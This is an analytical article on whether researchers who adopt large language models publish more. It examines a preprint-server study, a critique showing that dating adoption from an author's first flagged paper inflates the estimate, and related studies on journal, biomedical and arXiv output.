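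Experience makes a modest difference. On each server the team split authors at the median number of papers from 2018 to 2021, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer earlier papers | 0.444 (0.015) | 0.570 (0.029) | 0.631 (0.059) |
| More earlier papers | 0.339 (0.009) | 0.520 (0.016) | 0.600 (0.045) |

Only the arXiv gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Even the "less experienced" authors in the panel had at least four papers before 2022. The study has no data on beginners, who may gain much more or much less from an LLM than these authors did.

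### Differences by likely first language

If LLMs save time mainly on writing, they should most help researchers who take longest to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this using researchers' names and workplaces as stand-ins for their first language.

The team used two programs to classify names. One, trained on the US census and Florida's voter register, sorts names into broad racial categories, and the other assigns them to one of 12 ethnic groups. Each is right about 85% of the time. For workplaces, the team classified authors as East Asian if at least 80% of their affiliations were in China, Japan or South Korea, and as English-speaking if at least 80% were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. Because arXiv doesn't require authors to give an affiliation, the team used the country in which the submitter had registered for papers there, and applied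 it to the coauthors as well.

| Group | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asian names | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

These figures come from the caption of the supplement's chart, and one of them conflicts with the article. For Asian-named authors at Asian institutions on arXiv, the article gives 43.0% and the caption gives 37.7%. In the caption, 43.0% is the figure for authors with East Asian names wherever they work, so someone probably copied the wrong number into the article. The authors' posted version has the same mismatch. The article also reports that working in Asia is associated with an even larger effect on bioRxiv and SSRN, but doesn't mention arXiv there, which fits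 37.7% better.

The correction weakens the language explanation a little. If the advantage comes from help with English, Asian-named researchers who work in Asia should gain the most, and on bioRxiv and SSRN they do. On arXiv, researchers in this group gain less than East Asian-named researchers as a whole, many of whom work in English every day. The extra gain for Asian-named researchers at Asian institutions, compared with those at institutions in English-speaking countries, is statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

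A name is also a poor guide to someone's first language. A researcher called Chen may have been born in Toronto, and the Caucasian group includes Germans, Italians and Poles. When the racial classifier makes a mistake, it tends to assign people to the white group, which was the largest in its training data. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that these errors mix the groups, so the real difference between native and non-native speakers is probably larger than the measured one. This is right if the errors are unrelated to how much researchers publish.

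Merged author records might explain part of the gap between the groups, however. On arXiv, the team treated people with identical names as one author, and romanised Chinese names are often identical. A merged "Y. Wang" record gains papers whenever more people with that name start publishing, and it contains so many papers that at least one is almost certain to be flagged. The growth of Chinese research could then look like a productivity gain among Chinese adopters. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is larger on bioRxiv, where few records have only initials and the overall result held up with OpenAlex's identifiers.

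The bias that Renault and colleagues describe also grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, and papers from China contain LLM text far more often than papers from Britain. Groups that use LLMs more would therefore show a larger increase even if the tools did not raise anyone's output.

A country-by-country version of the arXiv analysis avoids some of these problems. The team ran the whole analysis separately in each of the 43 countries with at least 100 authors in the panel, so adopters in Japan, for instance, were compared only with non-adopters in Japan. Gains were again higher in countries where English is not the native language. National growth in research can't easily explain this pattern, since it affects both adopters and non-adopters in a country, but differences in how often papers are flagged still could.

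### Separate evidence on non-native writers

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied the same question by measuring how the language of 21.36 million abstracts changed from 2020 to 2024. They did not try to identify LLM users because the four detection tools they had tested on scientific abstracts flagged about 13% of the human-written ones and missed about 86% of those that an LLM had polished.

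In 2024, abstracts shifted towards longer words, a higher density of nouns and adjectives, and simpler sentences. Lin and colleagues compared 2.47 million articles by Chinese-named authors at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by English-named authors at American and British ones. The shift was stronger in the Chinese group, where average word length rose by about 0.1 characters relative to the other group. Japanese and Korean authors showed a similar pattern, while German and French authors showed little or none.

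Lin and colleagues linked the change to LLMs with an experiment. They had several models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, polish 1,000 abstracts by Chinese authors from 2020. The polished versions had denser vocabulary and simpler sentences, the same shift seen in the published literature. This is good evidence that non-native writers in East Asia use LLMs heavily for their English, and it doesn't depend on identifying which papers are LLM-assisted.

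The evidence on output is much weaker. Lin and colleagues took the number of papers each of 477,865 authors published in 2024 and subtracted that author's yearly average for 2020–2023. They then tested whether this difference was associated with a change in the author's vocabulary. In their main result, Chinese authors' output improved relative to that of English-named authors as vocabulary became more complex (coefficient 0.0013, $p<0.001$).

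That result comes mostly from the comparison with English-named authors, among whom more complex vocabulary was associated with slightly lower output, at −0.0015 papers a year for each unit of complexity. Adding the two coefficients gives −0.0002 for the Chinese authors, which is practically zero. Chinese authors whose writing changed most did not publish noticeably more than other Chinese authors.

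The relative gain is also tiny. Chinese authors' output had changed by about 0.085 papers a year less than that of English-named authors. At 0.0013 papers a year per unit, vocabulary complexity would have to rise by 65 units to make up the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues measure complexity in percentiles. If these units are percentile points too, 65 is a large rise, since average word length in the Chinese group rose by only about six points between 2023 and 2024. When they split the data by field, the relative gain was significant only in the health sciences.

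None of this contradicts the increases of 40% or more in the *Science* study. A change in vocabulary is a very noisy measure of LLM use, and noise pushes estimates towards zero. The paper also counts mostly journal articles, which appear long after they are written, and its data end on 1 November 2024. It supports the claim that researchers who write in a second language rely more on LLMs, but provides almost no evidence that they publish much more as a result.

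### Association and cause

The author effects in the regression remove permanent differences between researchers, and the month effects remove changes that everyone shares, but neither removes the effect of a change in one researcher's circumstances around the time of adoption. Suppose a biologist gets her own laboratory in 2023 and takes on three doctoral students. Her name starts to appear on more papers, and soon one of the students uses ChatGPT on an abstract. She would then be classified as an adopter, and her extra papers would be attributed to the LLM, although they came from having the new laboratory.

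Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that people who take up LLMs are not a random sample of researchers, and that the date of adoption may depend on how much someone is posting. None of the checks on thresholds, teams or fields addresses these problems, because each still compares people who chose to use an LLM with people who didn't. In their reply to Renault and colleagues, Kusumegi and colleagues defend only the existence and direction of the association between LLM use and output, not a causal effect or a specific size.

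## Whether the dating of adoption creates the increase

The economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue that first-detection timing, which dates adoption to the month of an author's first flagged paper, produces a rise in output even if LLMs have no effect on anyone. They posted their objection to the study in May 2026 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in August.

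Kusumegi and colleagues had already conceded that the date of adoption may depend on how much someone is posting. The new objection would apply even if every researcher had started using language models on a random date, because it concerns how the study identifies that date.

### Why the months before adoption are too quiet

Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability $p$, regardless of who wrote it or how. A month with $n$ papers then contains at least one flagged paper with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.15, that probability is 15% for a month with one paper, 28% for two and 56% for five. A month with no papers can't contain a flag. The first flag therefore tends to fall in a month when the author posted a lot of papers.

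Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) recognized this part of the problem and left the adoption month out of the headline estimate. The published chart omits it too. But the months before adoption are also skewed, in their case toward fewer papers. If an author's first flagged paper appears in May, none of the months from January to April can contain one, and months without flagged papers are more likely to have few papers or none. The months after May don't have to meet this condition.

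If authors post 0.2 papers a month, about the arXiv average in 2022, they post 200 papers in 1,000 author-months. With $p$ at 0.15, the detector flags 30 of these papers, in about 30 different months. Those months contain 35 papers in all, because a few have more than one. The other 970 months contain the remaining 165 papers, an average of 0.17 a month. Only months without a flag can come before adoption, but both kinds can come after it, so the later months average the usual 0.2. Output therefore seems to rise from 0.17 to 0.2 papers a month, or by 17.6%, even though nothing about the authors has changed.

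The general result takes one line of algebra. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the probability that a month has $n$ papers and no flag is

$$e^{-\mu}\frac{\mu^n}{n!}(1-p)^n=e^{-\mu p}\cdot e^{-\mu(1-p)}\frac{[\mu(1-p)]^n}{n!}$$

The factor $e^{-\mu p}$ is the probability that a month has no flag. What follows it is another Poisson distribution, with mean $\mu(1-p)$. Months before adoption therefore average $\mu(1-p)$ papers and months after it average $\mu$, so the false increase, in log points, is

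$$\log\frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)}=-\log(1-p)$$

Since $\mu$ cancels, the false increase is the same for prolific and occasional authors. For $p=0.15$ it is 0.163 log points, the 17.6% from the example. In that example, authors average 1.19 papers in the adoption month, seven times as many as in the month before. That ratio is largest for authors who rarely post, because one paper is large relative to their usual monthly output.

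Comparing adopters with non-adopters doesn't remove the false 17.6% increase. Non-adopters have no flagged papers, so all their months from January 2023 on are months without a flag, which average 0.17 papers. Their output therefore shows no change around their randomly assigned dates.

The headline coefficient is slightly different because its baseline is every month before adoption, including those in 2022. No paper from 2022 could count as flagged, so adopters' output that year is not artificially low, and their apparent rise is smaller. But non-adopters now seem to decline, from 0.2 papers a month in 2022 to 0.17 afterwards. In this simple model, that decline exactly makes up for the adopters' smaller rise, and the comparison again gives 17.6%.

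This mistake closely resembles one that medical researchers call immortal time bias. Patients who eventually fill a prescription must have survived until they filled it, so a study that counts the waiting time as time on the drug makes the drug look protective. In the LLM study, the waiting time is guaranteed to contain no flagged papers. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on event studies, cites both the objection to the LLM study and Samy Suissa's 2008 article on immortal time bias.

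A perfect detector wouldn't solve the problem either. A researcher who posts a paper every five months might post one in January, start using ChatGPT for everything in February, and post the next in June. The detector correctly flags the June paper, and the study dates her adoption to June. February to May, when she was using ChatGPT but posted nothing, then count as months before adoption. For this reason, Renault and colleagues argue that the study's checks with other thresholds and with GPTZero don't solve the problem. Those checks change $p$, and with it the size of the bias, but they keep the dating rule.

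### How large a false increase the formula allows

The formula's only input is the share of papers that the detector flags. According to the study, that share is 14.7% at the chosen threshold and 5.4% at the strictest one.

| Share of papers flagged | False increase, log points | False increase, percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4% (alpha above 0.5) | 0.056 | 5.7% |
| 14.7% (alpha above 0.1) | 0.159 | 17.2% |
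| 30% | 0.357 | 42.9% |

The dating of adoption would create the whole published coefficient of 0.362 only if the detector flagged 30.4% of papers, about twice as many as it did. At the detector's actual rate, the formula attributes 44% of the coefficient to dating. The published figure therefore can't be used to measure the size of the increase, but dating leaves more than half of it unexplained.

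By the same formula, timing could also explain the differences between groups. If the detector flagged 24% of arXiv papers by authors with East Asian names and 8% of those by authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, timing alone would produce the entire gap between the study's increases of 43.0% and 23.7%. Flag rates that far apart are quite possible. The study's evidence that LLMs help non-native speakers most is therefore weaker than its evidence that adopters post more.

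On arXiv, the increase is larger for less experienced authors than for more experienced ones (0.444 against 0.339). The formula does not depend on how much an author posts, so the dating of adoption could produce this gap only if the detector also flagged the less experienced authors' papers more often.

### Simulations and placebo tests

In the PNAS version, Renault and colleagues also reran the study's own data and code and restored the missing adoption month to the chart. Output jumps in that month, then falls to a lower level that stays above the baseline, as the formula predicts. This pattern doesn't show whether LLMs had an effect, because every adopter posted something that month and the jump would appear either way.

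They also simulated authors whose output varies at random from month to month and never responds to adoption. When they assigned adoption dates at random, the estimates centred on zero, as they should. When they dated adoption from each author's first flagged paper, they found an effect in 99.8% of simulations. That percentage shows that the bias is consistent but not that it is large, since with enough authors even a small bias appears almost every time.

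Renault and colleagues write that the simulated pattern closely matches the published one in both shape and magnitude, but the match depends on the flag rate they chose. Their chart averages 100 simulations of 10,000 authors each, with a flag probability of 0.3. At that rate the formula gives 0.357, almost exactly the published coefficient. At the detector's real rate of 14.7%, the same simulation should give less than half as much. The simulation therefore shows that first-detection timing can produce a result like the study's, but not that it produced this one.

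The placebo tests use real arXiv papers and keep the dating rule, but each replaces the LLM detector with a trigger that can't reflect LLM use. The table shows the average of the monthly coefficients in the May version, and the flag rate at which the formula would give that average.

| What counts as the first sign of "adoption" | Average coefficient | In percent | Flag rate that would produce it |
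| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An abstract flagged by the rebuilt LLM detector | 0.36 | 43% | 30% |
| An abstract containing a neutral keyword | 0.37 | 45% | 31% |
| A paper chosen at random | 0.30 | 35% | 26% |
| An abstract from before ChatGPT flagged by the detector | 0.11 | 12% | 10% |

The keywords in the PNAS version are "theory", "data" and "from", which people and LLMs are about equally likely to use, so an author's first abstract containing one of them is not a sign that the author has started using an LLM. Yet the method finds that authors post far more papers after such an abstract than before it. A rise in output after the first flagged paper is therefore no evidence that LLMs raise output, or even that output rose after authors adopted them.

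The estimates of 0.37 and 0.36 are close partly because of which words the team happened to pick, so their closeness doesn't show that LLM use contributed nothing. Renault and colleagues point out that the estimate grows with the frequency of the keyword, so a common word like "from" gives a larger effect. A rarer word would have put the placebo below the LLM estimate, and a more common one would have put it above.

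The test on papers from before ChatGPT is the only placebo without any LLM users in the data. For this test, the team moved the whole analysis to January 2020 through June 2022. The result was 0.11, less than a third of the estimate for the ChatGPT years. This supports the original study less than it seems to, because 0.11 is probably too low an estimate of the bias in 2023 and 2024. A detector flags fewer papers when nobody is using an LLM, and a lower flag rate means a smaller bias. Similarly, 0.30 and 0.37 are too high if their triggers fired more often than the real detector did.

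The PNAS version adds an "inverted treatment" test, which dates an author's adoption from their first abstract that scores *below* 0.1, the range the study treats as human writing. These authors' output also rises after "adoption", and by more than under the original definition. Interpreted the same way as the original result, this rise would mean that writing without an LLM makes researchers more productive.

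The inverted test is strong evidence that something is wrong with the method, but it is much less useful for measuring how wrong the 36.2% is. Well over half of all papers score below 0.1, and at the original detector's rate the share would be about 85%. At that share, the formula predicts an almost sevenfold rise in output. We would therefore expect a large result in the inverted test whether or not LLM users post more papers.

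### The authors' reply

Kusumegi and colleagues replied in August 2026 to the May version. The PNAS article came out the same month and doesn't cite their reply, and PNAS seems not to have published a separate response from them since. Neither team's latest arguments therefore address the other's. In particular, Renault and colleagues have not answered the reply's tests that hold the flag rate fixed, which are the most informative part of the exchange.

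The reply accepts the mechanism and calls the artifact "real but bounded." It argues that showing a method can produce a positive result without any effect doesn't prove there was no effect. That point is plainly right, and Renault and colleagues also make it in PNAS.

The reply next argues that the placebos are not true placebos. Random flags and neutral keywords fall on papers from 2023 and 2024, when many authors were using LLMs. If LLMs raised those authors' output, those authors wrote a larger share of the papers, and random flags would land on their papers more often. The placebo estimate would then include some of the real effect, and subtracting the estimate would understate that effect.

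Some of any real effect of LLMs would leak into the placebo estimate, but the leak must be small. Suppose that LLMs raise the output of a fifth of authors by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 papers a month, and leave everyone else at 0.2. If 14.7% of papers are flagged at random over 18 months, LLM users make up about 25% of the authors with a flagged paper and 16% of those without one. Compared with 2022, output is up by 12.5% in the first group and by 8% in the second, a difference of about 4%. Even an effect this strong would add only about 0.04 log points to the placebo estimate, so it can explain only a small part of a coefficient of 0.30.

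### Why random flags give more than the formula predicts

This matters because random flags on real papers produce larger estimates than the formula does at the same flag rate. The reply attributes the difference to random flags picking up real adopters. But the difference could also arise without LLMs, because the formula assumes that researchers post at a constant rate, while their actual output rises and falls over the years with grants, students, illness and changes of job.

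Suppose half of all authors go from 0.2 papers a month in 2022 to 0.3 from 2023 on, and the other half drop to 0.1, all for reasons unrelated to LLMs. If 14.7% of papers are flagged at random, about 55% of the authors whose output grew get at least one flag by June 2024, but only 23% of those whose output fell. From 2023 on, authors with a flag average 0.24 papers a month, 20% more than in 2022, and those without one average 0.17, 13% less. This difference adds to the artifact in the formula. The study's estimate dilutes it somewhat, because it also counts part of 2023 as time before adoption, but it remains much larger than the leak from real LLM users. Going from 2.4 papers a year to 3.6 or to 1.2 is not unusual for a scientist.

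Short bursts of papers could push the estimate in either direction. If a project yields three papers in one spring, the first flag is likely to fall on one of them, and the burst then raises the paper count in the months just before the flag as well as just after it.

Ordinary ups and downs therefore seem the better explanation for most of the gap between random flags and the formula. Flagging 14.7% of papers at random in the 2020–2022 data, where there are no LLM users, could test this. If the estimate still exceeded 0.159, changes in researchers' careers would have to be the cause, but if it fell to about 0.159, the reply's explanation would look much stronger.

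Either way, the formula's 17.2% underestimates the total bias in real data. Random flags are a better benchmark because they include the effect of growing and shrinking careers.

### Holding the flag rate fixed

Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the random placebo with a flag rate equal to the detector's. At the 0.1 threshold, the detector's flags gave an estimate 0.119 log points higher than random flags did, or about 13%. At the 0.5 threshold, the difference was 0.183 log points, or about 20%.

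This is a much better test than the original placebos. Both sides of the comparison use the same dating rule and flag the same share of papers, so the artifact in the formula should be equal on both. If LLM use were unrelated to output, the excess should be close to zero. If the reply is right that the placebo includes some real adopters, the true excess is slightly larger than 0.119.

The remaining weakness is that the detector's flags, unlike random ones, are probably not spread evenly across authors. Some people use an LLM for every abstract, some never do, and some have a natural style that the detector mistakes for an LLM's. In an extreme case, half of all authors would never get a flag, and the detector would have to flag 29.4% of the other half's papers to keep the average at 14.7%. All the adopters would come from that other half, and their false increase over the month before adoption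 would be 0.35 log points instead of 0.16. The difference is larger than the whole excess of 0.119.

Uneven flagging could explain some of the excess, but it doesn't refute the reply's result. The extreme case is unrealistic, and uneven flagging would affect a single pooled coefficient much less than the monthly ones, because the pooled baseline includes 2022, when no paper could count as flagged. A placebo that chose papers at random would not reveal this effect. A stricter placebo would give each author a random flag rate, with rates varying across authors as much as the real ones do.

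In another comparison in the reply, Kusumegi and colleagues ranked papers by alpha, then flagged the same number from the top of the ranking and from the bottom. Personal style should concentrate low scores among certain authors much as it does high scores, so this comparison partly allows for uneven flagging. Flagging the papers with the highest alphas produced larger estimates than flagging those with the lowest.

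In the inverted test, abstracts with low scores produced the bigger rise, but they were also far more numerous. With equal numbers, the abstracts that look most like LLM writing go with the bigger rise. This is the best evidence in the exchange that alpha has some connection with output that the timing of first detection doesn't create.

It is evidence of a direction but a poor guide to size, because the bottom of the ranking contains the people least likely to be using an LLM. When they are treated as the "adopters", many real LLM users end up in the comparison group, and any real gain those users made pulls the low-alpha estimate down. The gap between the two estimates would then exaggerate the association. Also, an abstract whose sentences all look human gets an alpha of exactly zero. There are probably a great many of these, and choosing among them is close to choosing at random, so the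 bottom group's flags would be less concentrated on particular authors than the top group's.

Kusumegi and colleagues also re-estimated the association with designs that avoid first-detection timing altogether, and again found it to be positive.

### Why the estimate shrinks at stricter thresholds

The exchange also helps explain why the original study's arXiv estimate falls from 0.362 to 0.201 as the alpha threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Kusumegi and colleagues attributed the drop to misclassification, with real LLM users counted as non-adopters, while Renault and colleagues argued that timing bias is smaller when a detector flags fewer papers.

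If the timing explanation is right, the false increase should fall by 0.103, from 0.159 to 0.056, as the share of flagged papers drops from 14.7% to 5.4%. The published estimate for arXiv fell by 0.161, so the formula accounts for nearly two-thirds of the decline without any adjustment to make it fit.

This explanation fits bioRxiv less well, where the estimate fell by 0.371. Even if the bias had disappeared at the strict threshold, a drop that large would require the detector to have flagged 31% of bioRxiv abstracts at the 0.1 threshold. That seems high for 2023 and early 2024, so misclassification or something else must have contributed to the drop.

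In their check without "unclear" authors, Kusumegi and colleagues tried three different scores for LLM-written abstracts, but in every version an author counted as an adopter only if no earlier abstract scored above 0.1.

| Score needed to count as LLM-written | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.15 | 0.353 | 0.532 | 0.596 |
| Above 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.548 | 0.670 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.637 | 0.719 |

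The timing bias should therefore be the same in all three rows. The arXiv estimates hardly change from row to row, as they would if timing alone produced them. On bioRxiv and SSRN, the estimates rise by more than 0.1, which the formula doesn't predict. A larger gain among heavy LLM users would explain the rise, but so would a higher flag rate among them, since authors with one abstract above 0.5 probably have others above 0.1. The bioRxiv and SSRN estimates therefore count slightly in favour of the study's conclusion, and the arXiv estimates don't favour either side.

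The reply's own numbers are more telling, because they show the excess over random flags growing from 0.119 to 0.183 at the 0.5 threshold. If misclassification were the main reason for the shrinking estimate, this excess should shrink too, because real LLM users would still be in the comparison group. Only the part of the estimate that random flags reproduce shrinks. On arXiv, then, Renault and colleagues seem to be right about why stricter thresholds give lower estimates. The same numbers are evidence against the idea that timing explains everything. If it did, the excess would be near zero at both thresholds.

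### What remains of the 36 percent

The 36.2% isn't a usable estimate of how many more papers LLM users post, because the dating rule inflates it. The inflation is large whether we calculate it from the formula or measure it with random flags. The study doesn't defend the number either, because any such estimate applies only to one generation of models and one period, but the bias is the more immediate problem.

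The exchange doesn't support an estimate of zero effect. Renault and colleagues write in PNAS that their findings don't imply that LLMs have no effect on productivity. Their simulation and their random and keyword placebos match the published estimate only at flag rates that the study's detector probably didn't reach.

The best available measure of the increase that dating does not explain is the excess over random flags at the same rate, which is about 13% at the study's own threshold and 20% at the strict one. If the reply's estimate at the 0.1 threshold is close to the published 0.362, random flags reproduce about two-thirds of it. The 13% and 20% could be too high if the detector's flags are concentrated on certain authors, and too low if the placebo or comparison group includes real LLM users. Even if accurate, they measure an association and do not show that LLMs caused it.

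For an average arXiv author in the study, who posted 2.38 papers in 2022, an increase of 13% to 20% means one additional paper every two to three years. The study originally estimated one about every 14 months. The subgroup figures, which reach 89.3%, need at least as large a correction, and probably a larger one for groups whose papers the detector flags most often. Renault and colleagues rebuilt only the arXiv data, but the study dated adoption in the same way on bioRxiv and SSRN, so its figures for those servers are also too high. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about writing style and later publication, which compares papers with one another and doesn't depend on when anyone started using an LLM.

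## What other designs and other data show about output

Dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper inflates the published 36.2%, because output in the months before that paper is artificially low. A better estimate requires a different design or different data. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues re-estimated the increase in three ways that avoid those months. Other teams have studied journal articles, biomedical papers and the total output of whole preprint servers.

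### Three re-estimates from the study's authors

The simplest re-estimate identifies adopters in one year and measures their output in other months. Kusumegi and colleagues took authors with a flagged paper in 2023 and compared their monthly output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. Output was 17.3% higher in 2024, or 25.1% higher with the stricter alpha threshold of 0.5. The same calculation on data from before ChatGPT gave changes of −0.9% and 0.0%.

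This comparison has no control group. If researchers in general were posting more by 2024, the 17.3% includes that growth. The pre-ChatGPT result only partly substitutes for a control group, because it comes from the pandemic years, when output may have followed a different trend.

The later period is also closer to 2023. Its midpoint is nine months after the middle of 2023, while the earlier period's midpoint is fifteen months before it. Every flagged author posted something in 2023, and people active in one year are more likely to be active nine months away than fifteen. This favours 2024 a little, but the pre-ChatGPT calculation should have the same flaw, and its result was about zero.

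Another re-estimate keeps the monthly dating but changes the control group. For each month from January 2023 to March 2024, the team matched authors first flagged that month with authors who posted the same number of papers that month and had not yet been flagged. Some of these controls were flagged later. Suppose flags are random and two authors with no earlier flag each post three papers in May. Chance alone decides which of them becomes an "adopter" that month. Selecting authors with no earlier flag makes output before May artificially low for both, and there is no such restriction afterwards, so the false increase is the same for both and cancels out.

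The result is 0.068 log points, or about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.083. The estimates on pre-ChatGPT data are close to zero and not significant in any month. Kusumegi and colleagues call the 7% a lower bound because some controls adopt LLMs later, and any gain they make after adopting shrinks the difference.

That is right about future adopters, but uneven flagging could again push the estimate up. The authors flagged in May are mostly heavy users of LLMs, and a heavy user who had not been flagged before May must have posted especially little until then. The formula for the false increase gives 0.072 log points for flag rates of 20% among adopters and 14% among controls, slightly more than the whole estimate. The pre-ChatGPT test can't rule this out because there were no heavy users at the time. The estimate is also positive for authors first flagged in January 2023,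 which is odd because ChatGPT had been out for only a month and many flags must have been false, though a single month is weak evidence.

The remaining re-estimate, which uses no adoption date, tests whether an author's LLM use in one quarter predicts their output in the next, after controlling for permanent differences between authors and changes that all authors share.

| LLM use in the previous quarter | Coefficient, ChatGPT years | Coefficient, before ChatGPT |
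| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alpha | 0.103 | −0.086 |
| Share of papers with alpha above 0.1 | 0.031 | −0.023 |
| Share of papers with alpha above 0.5 | 0.071 | −0.101 |

The coefficients for the ChatGPT years are all highly significant. The earlier ones are not, and they are imprecise, with some as large as the later ones but opposite in sign. Still, a rough calculation from the published p-values gives an upper limit of about 0.03 for average alpha before ChatGPT, well below 0.103.

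The effect seems small. The equation is linear, so 0.031 apparently means that an author posts 0.031 more papers in the quarter after all of their papers were flagged than in the quarter after none were. arXiv authors in the original study averaged about 0.6 papers a quarter in 2022, so this is an increase of roughly 5%. The design misses any gain that takes longer than a quarter to appear, and it can't separate the effect of an LLM from that of a busy period. For example, someone who is finishing several projects may use ChatGPT on the first manuscript in spring and post the others in summer.

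### Journal articles in the social sciences

The largest estimates come from peer-reviewed articles. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, followed social scientists and psychologists from 2021 to 2024 in Scopus, a database of academic publications. They started with 65 words typical of LLM prose and kept those whose frequency at least tripled between 2022 and 2024. They counted an author as a user if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before.

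The team matched 8,120 users with 24,360 non-users who had similar earlier output, fields, countries and career lengths. Users published 15% more papers than the non-users in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. The 2024 figure matches arXiv's 36.2% by coincidence, because the two come from different kinds of papers, periods and ways of identifying users.

In a later version of their paper, Filimonovic and colleagues extended the data to 2025 and changed the statistical model. They now estimate increases of 19% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. Matched authors had averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so a 72% increase is about 0.46 extra papers a year.

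The timing of first detection doesn't affect these figures, because the comparison starts with ChatGPT's release for everyone. But the later version acknowledges a related problem with the design, which is that people who publish more after 2022 have more text in which a marker word can appear.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Every author publishes two papers before ChatGPT, neither containing a marker word. Afterwards, half publish one paper and half publish three, for reasons unrelated to LLMs, and each paper has a 10% chance of containing a marker word. Then 10% of the authors with one paper are counted as users, compared with 27% of those with three. Users average 2.46 papers and non-users 1.90, a 30% difference even though LLMs had no effect on output. Matching authors on earlier output doesn't remove the difference, since they all started with two papers.

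The same problem could make the increase appear to grow over time. If 5% of papers from 2023 contain a marker word and 20% of papers from 2025 do, an author whose only recent paper appeared in 2025 is four times as likely to count as a user as one whose only recent paper appeared in 2023. Users' papers will then be concentrated in 2025, whatever effect LLMs have on output. The 19% figure for 2023 is also suspicious because many articles published that year were written before ChatGPT existed.

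Filimonovic and colleagues varied the design in many ways, and the 2025 estimate stayed between 52% and 88%. The lowest estimate comes from classifying authors only by papers they wrote alone, so that a coauthor's use of an LLM doesn't get them counted as users. By 2025, the vocabulary of users' abstracts had also become about 10% more varied relative to that of non-users' abstracts, so the classification probably does capture a real change in writing. But all these versions identify users from text published in the same years as the output they measure, which makes the 72% estimate much less reliable than its stability suggests.

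Some differences between groups resemble those in the preprint study. The 2025 increase is 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English and 57% in English-speaking ones. It is also larger in coding-heavy fields (97%) than in fields that depend mostly on writing (62%). That could be an early sign that LLMs help with more than prose, but the coding group had only 2,122 researchers.

### Biomedical authors

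In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), Liu, He and colleagues avoid much of this problem. They used Liang and colleagues' mixture method to estimate the share of LLM-written sentences in the full text of over two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. They then compared the change in each author's share between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 with the change in that author's number of papers. The design has no adoption date, and an average share doesn't automatically rise when someone publishes more.

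Authors whose LLM share rose more also increased their output more, but the association is modest. In papers from China, the share rose by 0.102, one of the larger national increases. The coefficients link a rise of that size to about 0.25 extra papers over two years for first authors and 0.34 for corresponding authors, who usually oversee the work. Average output in the sample fell slightly at the same time, possibly because the pandemic had temporarily raised it.

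The main weakness of this correlation is that either change could have caused the other. Liu and colleagues found larger increases in LLM text among first authors who had published a lot in the current and previous year. A heavy workload may lead researchers to use an LLM, so the extra papers may be partly the reason for the LLM use. Errors in measuring LLM text, however, would make the association look weaker than it is.

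### Two million preprints

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, counted 2.1 million preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv (for medicine) and SocArXiv (for the social sciences) from January 2016 to August 2025, and tested whether the trend in monthly submissions changed after ChatGPT's release. They did not try to identify LLM users, so the timing objection doesn't apply, but the results can't show who was responsible for any change.

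After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions to arXiv grew faster, by an additional 477 papers each month. The model's other coefficient, a drop of 42,045 papers a month, is the gap between the old trend line and the new one when the new line is extended back to the start of the data in 2016. Qi and colleagues describe it as a short-term contraction, but submissions can't have fallen that much, because arXiv received only about 15,000 papers a month on average over the period. Together, the two coefficients imply a small dip at ChatGPT's release and roughly 13,000 more submissions a month by August 2025 than under the earlier trend.

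It is unclear how much of that is due to LLMs. The earlier trend covers June 2020 to November 2022, when arXiv's growth had slowed, so even a return to the previous pace would look like an increase. The same slowdown weakens the before-and-after re-estimate, whose pre-ChatGPT version covers almost the same years. AI research was also booming, with AI-related papers rising from under 5% of arXiv's submissions before ChatGPT to nearly 20% by mid-2025. The acceleration on SocArXiv, at 2.4 papers a month with a standard error of 4.6, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

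Qi and colleagues also report that "revision intervals" became about 30% shorter after 2020, and attribute this to LLMs. These intervals are the gaps between one author's successive submissions, not between versions of a paper, so they are another measure of output. The decline also began before ChatGPT. The most recent years may contain only short gaps, because a gap still open in August 2025 isn't in the data.

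The study's figures for output per author don't fit such a large change. If every gap between papers were 30% shorter, authors would post about 43% more papers. But the average arXiv author posted between 2.3 and 2.7 papers a year throughout the decade, with a gradual rise after ChatGPT. Even an increase from 2.3 to 2.7 would be only 17%.

Kwon and Yang (2025) likewise found in more than 218,000 computer science papers that output rose after ChatGPT's release, according to *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026). Computer science is the field where LLM use is hardest to separate from the growth of AI research.

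### Why "three times as many papers" measures something else

A much bigger number circulated in early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't. "AI" here means a research method, such as a neural network that classifies cell images, so a biologist who uses ChatGPT only to polish manuscripts normally doesn't count as an AI user. The study covers 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, a period mostly before ChatGPT.

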